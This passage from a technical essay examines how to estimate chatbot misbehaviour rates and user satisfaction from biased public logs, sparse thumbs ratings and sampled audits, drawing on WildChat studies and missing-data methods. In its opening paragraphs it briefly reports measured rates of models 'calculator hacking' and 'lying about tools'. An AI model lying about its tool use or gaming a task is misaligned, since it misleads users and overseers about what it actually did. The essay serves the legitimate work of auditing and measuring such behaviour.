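Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat dataset could substitute for them. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in OpenAI's real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from replaying OpenAI's own recent conversations. When used to compare two models, the WildChat estimates correctly identified which misbehaved more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

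Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Using WildChat, they found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. However, they needed a range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the predictions. This still separates common misbehaviours from rare ones, because the rates span four orders of magnitude, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether a particular rate had doubled.

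Errors were much larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools. The replayed conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll note that 3% contained only a greeting.

### Who used WildChat

WildChat's creators let people use OpenAI's models through Hugging Face for free and without an account, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, suggest that this may have attracted technically minded people, people with low incomes or in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. The warning about publication may have deterred people with confidential questions.

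Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They sampled these users at random within activity levels so they could describe occasional and frequent users separately.

| Topic | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
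| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users made the kinds of requests that Copilot's frequent users did, and in larger proportions. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the distributions of all 30 topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's least active users and 0.19 for Copilot's most active users. They conclude that WildChat overrepresents proficient "power users". Part of the difference may come from the product, since Copilot was attached to a search engine and people often used it to look things up. Copilot's users are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users either.

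Other public collections have their own selection problems. ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to share through a browser extension, and the comparison site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M probably changes what people ask.

### Heavy users and one-time visitors

Distinguishing the average user from the average conversation resolves much of the apparent conflict between the finding about power users and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). That paper found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had only one conversation. If 95% had one each, they supplied about 2.5 million of the 4.7 million conversations. The other 5% supplied the remaining 47%, an average of about 17 conversations each.

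The two studies also measured different things. Hicke and Tomlinson compared what people asked for, not how often they came back. A daily ChatGPT user could visit WildChat once and still write like an experienced user.

These "users" are network addresses. One person can have several, and software can send requests from many. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of conversations in the full dataset began with a long template shared by at least 100 conversations. One template, which instructed a chatbot on a gaming platform, accounted for 200,698 conversations. Surges in this automated traffic coincided with surges in new addresses, so many apparent one-time visitors may not have been separate people. Most of the surges came after August 2024, too late to affect the conversations that OpenAI replayed.

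Heavy users did affect the earlier data. Gupta and colleagues examined 573,453 English conversations from the first release and found that 34% asked for fiction, including role-play and erotica. Just 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced over 80% of those conversations. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced the share of fiction to 7.1%.

The share of fiction affects safety estimates because automatic filters labelled 35% of the fiction conversations toxic, compared with 7% of the rest. If fiction made up 7.1% of conversations and the rates within each group stayed the same, the overall share labelled toxic would fall from 17% to about 9%.

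Neither figure is automatically right for ChatGPT. A rate per answer should count every answer, including the many that go to heavy users, while a measure of the typical user's experience should weight each person equally. In either case, an auditor needs to know how much of ChatGPT's traffic is fiction, and can then post-stratify WildChat to match. That assumes fiction requests are similar on both services, which is doubtful if people went to WildChat to avoid having an account. The estimate would also be less precise than one from the same number of independent conversations, because so many of WildChat's conversations come from the same few people.

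Donated histories avoid some of these problems. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donate them. The 138,231 donated conversations averaged six exchanges each, compared with 2.6 for a sample of 300 equally active WildChat users. Donors had presumably written most of their messages before they heard of the study, so the prospect of publication is less likely to have influenced what they wrote.

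But the donors also selected themselves. They all came from a paid survey platform, and the study required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users. A broader donation study could invite people at random and accept short histories. It could also include people who do not let OpenAI train on their data, which would help estimate k for one of the groups missing from the simulation. However, these people may be the least willing to donate their conversations.

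## Rewards missing from hospital records: models for outcome-driven response

Hospital records can be incomplete for the same reason as feedback logs. If staff order fewer tests for patients who are getting worse, the records contain too high a share of good results. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, tested a correction for this problem on data from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their method belongs to a family of models in which the outcome can affect whether it is recorded. These models all need extra information or an added assumption, because the counts alone leave more unknowns than equations, as Morandi and Viswanathan found with thumbs ratings.

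### Hiding bad results from the sepsis records

Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate how patients would fare under a treatment rule that their doctors had not followed, a problem similar to forecasting a new chatbot's behaviour from an old one's logs. They used records of 13,943 patients over ten four-hour periods. For each period, the records included 48 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. The reward was the fall in the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, by the next period.

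The records contained every reward, so the researchers could hide some and compare each method's estimate with one from the complete data. They hid 20% to 80% of the rewards, mostly low ones. Each increase of one standard deviation in a reward multiplied the odds that it stayed visible by about 7.4.

The simplest comparison method used only the visible rewards. The second was inverse propensity weighting. The third, imputation, predicted each hidden reward from visible ones in similar situations. A fourth method counted hidden rewards as zero. It produced estimates in the thousands and is not in the table.

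| Estimated total reward | 20% hidden | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Visible rewards only | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Imputation | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

(The first row changes because the treatment rule lowers doses whenever the previous reward is missing.)

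Wei and colleagues' method stays close to the complete-data result when 20% of rewards are missing. At 80%, its estimate is more than twice the correct figure, and the standard error of 0.03 does not reflect this error, although the method still removed over 70% of the error that came from using only the visible rewards. Their claim that the method stays close even when most rewards are missing therefore does not hold at 80%.

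Imputation did worst because it learned from rewards that were too good and carried its errors from one period to the next. The weighting method was also at a disadvantage because correct weights depend on the hidden reward, which the researchers had to replace with a prediction.

### What the patient's next measurements reveal

Wei and colleagues' method uses a shadow variable, a variable recorded for everyone that is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, unrelated to whether that outcome was observed. Their shadow variable was the patient's next set of measurements. They assumed that if two patients had the same current measurements, treatment and reward, their next measurements would not depend on whether the reward was visible. Under this assumption, the relationship between rewards and later measurements is the same for visible and hidden rewards, so the method can estimate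 it from the visible rewards and use it to infer the hidden ones from later measurements.

The assumption was guaranteed to hold here because the researchers' formula for hiding rewards did not use the next measurements. The shadow variable was also unusually informative. The SOFA score is one of the 48 measurements, so subtracting the next score from the current one gives the hidden reward exactly. The neural networks had to learn this relationship, and the error at 80% shows that they learned it imperfectly. A developer cannot calculate a missing rating from a chat log in this way.

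### An automated grade as a shadow variable

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, propose using a language model's grade of each conversation instead. Suppose such a grader passes 90% of the 800 conversations with a thumbs-up, 30% of the 800 with a thumbs-down, and 78% of all 100,000. If it treats rated and unrated conversations alike once user satisfaction is taken into account, then

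0.78 = 0.9 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

and q is 80%, the true share. The pass rate supplies the missing third equation.

Post-stratifying by grade uses the same numbers but gives the wrong answer. Of the rated conversations that passed, 75% have a thumbs-up, compared with 12.5% of those that failed. Weighting these two rates by the shares of all conversations that passed and failed gives 61%. This calculation assumes that among conversations with the same grade, users who rated were as satisfied as users who did not. The shadow-variable calculation instead assumes that among equally satisfied users, those who rated got the same mix of grades as those who did not.

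The grader can be harsh or lenient, as long as it distinguishes satisfactory conversations from unsatisfactory ones. With 1,600 ratings, the margin of error in the example is about three points. It would be about 28 points if the grader passed 60% of the satisfactory conversations and 50% of the unsatisfactory ones.

The method fails if something affects both the grade and the decision to rate. Suppose half of all answers are long, whether or not they satisfy users. Among answers that satisfied users, the grader passes 95% of long ones and 85% of short ones. Among those that did not, it passes 40% of long ones and 20% of short ones. Users also rate short answers three times as often as long ones. The pass rates among rated conversations are then 87.5% and 25%, instead of 90% and 30%, and the estimate rises to 85%. Doing the calculation separately for long and short answers gives 80% again,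 but the developer can do this only for characteristics they record, such as length.

Chen and colleagues advise asking the grader about results, such as whether the chatbot completed the task. Telling the grader about the user's history or personality might make the grade more accurate, but it could also make the grade predict who rates more accurately. Researchers cannot test the assumption with ordinary feedback, so Chen and colleagues also offer a version that lets the odds of rating vary with the grade by a chosen factor and reports a range.

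A pass-or-fail grade is enough for thumbs ratings but usually not for five-star ratings, because they have five unknown response rates. When the grade is not enough, Chen and colleagues' method finds the lowest and highest averages that fit the data. In partly simulated tests on customer-service chats, these ranges were about 89% narrower than worst-case bounds, and their midpoints had about 41% less error than estimates from older methods for nonignorable selection.

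### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, adds an assumption about distributions. One equation describes the outcome and another describes willingness to respond. The unexplained parts of the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation c. For a satisfaction score with standard deviation σ, this implies

average among raters = average among all users + c × σ × λ

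Here λ depends only on the response rate. It is about 2.5 when 1.6% of users rate and 1.4 when 20% do. If c is −0.3, ratings from 1.6% of users average 0.75 standard deviations too low.

The parameter c is hard to estimate. With detailed scores, it can be estimated from the shape of their distribution, because selection makes a bell curve lopsided. But many outcomes are lopsided even without selection, and an analyst using the model would mistake this for selection. Thumbs ratings take only two values, so they have no shape from which to estimate c.

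Because Heckman's model uses a single correlation, it also assumes that willingness to respond either always rises or always falls with satisfaction. It therefore cannot represent a pattern found in research that Chen and colleagues cite, where people with extreme opinions in either direction are more likely to review products.

Bailey (2018) argues that selection models are unwieldy or impossible to use with most conventional survey data, and that pollsters should design surveys to suit them. The model needs a response instrument, a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating in a random half of conversations, and the rating rate in that half rises from 1.6% to 20%. This lowers λ by 1.1. If the average score rises by 0.33 standard deviations, c must be −0.3, and the developer can work out the average for all users.

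### Randomly asking for a rating

Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, tested such an instrument in a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an online panel. About half, chosen at random, got political questions as usual. The others could first choose whether to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and those who did not choose politics counted as nonrespondents. The response rate was 61% in the first group and 22% in the second.

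Of the people who answered, 77% said they were certain to vote in November. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, and models using the instrument lowered it to about 57%. Estimated approval of Donald Trump barely changed for the whole sample, but among white Midwesterners it rose from 43% with ordinary weights to 58% with the models. No official count can confirm these figures, because they concern intentions and opinions.

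Suppose a chatbot developer randomly divides the 100,000 conversations in half and displays a prominent request to rate in one half.

| Conversations | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 without a request | 1% | 4% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 50,000 with a request | 33% | 67% | 13,333 | 6,735 | 66% |

The developer sees only the last three columns. The rise from 50% to 66% suggests that users who need a reminder are more satisfied than those who rate unprompted. To estimate the true share, Bailey assumes that the request multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor regardless of opinion. If 50% of users were satisfied, the factor would have to be about 70 for satisfied users and 23 for dissatisfied ones to produce these counts. The two factors are equal, at about 50, only if 80% are satisfied.

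The request has to greatly increase the odds of rating. If it only doubled them, the positive share would rise from 50% to 51%, too small a change to distinguish from chance with about 1,600 ratings.

The method also depends on the assumption about odds. Suppose the request instead multiplies everyone's probability of rating by ten, from 1% to 10% for satisfied users and from 4% to 40% for dissatisfied ones. Half the ratings are then positive with or without the request, so an analyst using the method would conclude that there was no selection and that 50% of users were satisfied.

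A request can also change the rating. If one in ten dissatisfied users who answer the request clicks thumbs-up out of politeness, the estimate in the table's example rises from 80% to 83%. Bailey warns that if a request mainly attracts people with one opinion, the estimate could be worse than one from ordinary weighting. A neutrally worded request is therefore safer than one such as "Enjoying this chat?"

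### Asking a second time

Repeated requests can help even without random assignment. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used a postal survey about the 2020 American presidential election. Of the people who replied to the first invitation, 88% said they had voted, compared with 82% of those who replied only after the second. The official turnout of 66.4% implies that only about 42% of the people who never replied had voted.

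| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Respondents only | 86.2% |
| Treating nonrespondents like the late respondents | 84.2% |
| Adjusting for demographics and survey design | 80.6% |
| Model using both invitations | 66.5% |
| Official turnout | 66.4% |

The model assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, having voted multiplies the odds of replying by the same factor at both invitations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be tested with the data. The assumption could fail if some people always answer the first invitation, because the people left for the second would then differ in other ways.

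The match with official turnout is partly luck. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 54.8% to 78.1%. A random sample of 64 people would give an interval about as wide, although this analysis covered 3,892. Other versions of the model gave estimates between 61% and 73%. Turnout was also self-reported, so some of the original error may have come from people who falsely said they had voted.

The same survey randomised features such as its title and whether a cash payment was visible in the envelope, but these affected response too weakly to serve as instruments. A chatbot developer could try both approaches by asking for a rating after a conversation and again the next day. But if few people answer either request, the estimate will be very imprecise.

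### Assuming a gap between raters and everyone else

A pattern-mixture model describes the outcomes of respondents and nonrespondents separately and adds an assumed difference between them. In the original example, 1.6% of conversations have a rating and half of the ratings are positive. If satisfaction is d percentage points higher among unrated conversations, then

q = 0.016 × 50% + 0.984 × (50% + d)

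| Assumed gap, d | Share of all conversations that were satisfactory |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 60% |
| 20 points | 70% |
| 30.5 points | 80% |

Since nearly all conversations are unrated, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed gap between rated and unrated conversations. But this assumption is easy to understand and discuss. A product manager may have no opinion about a correlation between two error terms but can judge whether a 30-point gap is plausible. Letting the gap take every possible value gives the worst-case bounds.

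The gap can also be expressed as a ratio of odds. In the example, the odds of satisfaction are 1 to 1 among rated conversations and about 4.1 to 1 among unrated ones. The ratio of about 4.1 is close to the response ratio κ of 4, and the two would be equal if κ compared odds of rating instead of rates. So when few users rate, choosing a range for κ amounts to choosing a range for the gap.

Earlier data can suggest the size of the gap, much as Chooi used the strength of selection from one election to correct a poll for another. A developer without such data can measure the gap directly.

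### Judging 400 unrated conversations

Suppose the developer draws 400 of the 98,400 unrated conversations at random, has every one judged, and finds that 322 were satisfactory. That is 80.5%. Adding the 800 thumbs-up from the rated conversations gives

(800 + 0.805 × 98,400) / 100,000 = 80%

The margin of error is about four points. This audit sample requires no assumption about why people rate, and it would not have to be larger for ten million conversations. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgements, so tracking small changes between releases requires a larger sample, especially if the developer wants separate figures for many topics or languages.

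Automated grades can reduce this cost through prediction-powered inference. The developer grades every conversation automatically, has people judge a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the grader:

q̂ = w × (pass rate for all conversations) + average of (human verdict − w × grade) in the sample

For each conversation, the human verdict and the grade are each 1 or 0. The weight w determines how much the estimate relies on the grader, and setting it to zero leaves only the human verdicts. With the grader from the earlier example, the best weight is about 0.56, and 266 human verdicts are as informative as 400 without the grader. If the grader passed 97% of satisfactory conversations and 10% of the others, about 100 verdicts would be as informative as those 400.

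The gains can be much smaller in practice. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models answer survey questions in place of people. The average error was 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on how they prepared the models. Correcting the results with 100 human answers reduced the error to 3% to 5%.

At best, adding the models' answers to the human answers improved precision only as much as collecting 14% more human answers would have. Giving the models full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. Krsteski and colleagues also found that human answers were more useful for correcting the models' estimates than for training the models. A grader that reads the whole conversation may help more, because it has more information than their models, which used people's demographics and sometimes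 their earlier answers.

The human verdicts must cover a random sample. If the developer used the 1,600 thumbs ratings as those verdicts and chose the best weight for them, the estimate would be 61%, the same as from post-stratifying by grade. Chen and colleagues developed their shadow-variable method for available labels that are not a random sample.

### When judges and users disagree

An audit measures what its judges think, and outside judges may miss what mattered to the user. If 80% of conversations satisfied users, and judges approve 95% of those and half of the rest, they will approve 86% on average, however many conversations they read. This gap is measurement error when the audit is meant to estimate satisfaction, but it may be acceptable for harm or factual accuracy, where users can be wrong.

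A developer can correct for it by having the judges read some rated conversations too. Their verdicts then serve as a shadow variable, like the automated grades. The crowdworkers in the BlenderBot 3 study approved about 90% of the messages with a thumbs-up, about 48% of those with a thumbs-down, and 82% of all messages. The formula gives

(0.82 − 0.48) / (0.90 − 0.48) = 81%

as the share of all messages that users liked. Reweighting the same ratings by the crowdworkers' verdicts gave only 54%. The lower figure is right if rating depends on the quality that crowdworkers perceive and not on the user's own opinion, and the higher one is right if it depends only on the user's opinion.

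The truth may lie in between. If dissatisfied users are especially likely to rate obviously bad messages, crowdworkers will have approved a smaller share of the thumbs-down messages than of the disliked messages that nobody rated. The 81% figure would then be too high.

Asking randomly chosen users for their own opinions avoids this problem but brings back nonresponse. If 240 of 400 users reply and 193 of them are satisfied, the satisfied share of all 400 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Bailey notes that even months-long academic surveys struggle to reach a 40% response rate. But if the developer randomly chooses some of these users to receive extra reminders or a payment, the extra effort can serve as a response instrument.
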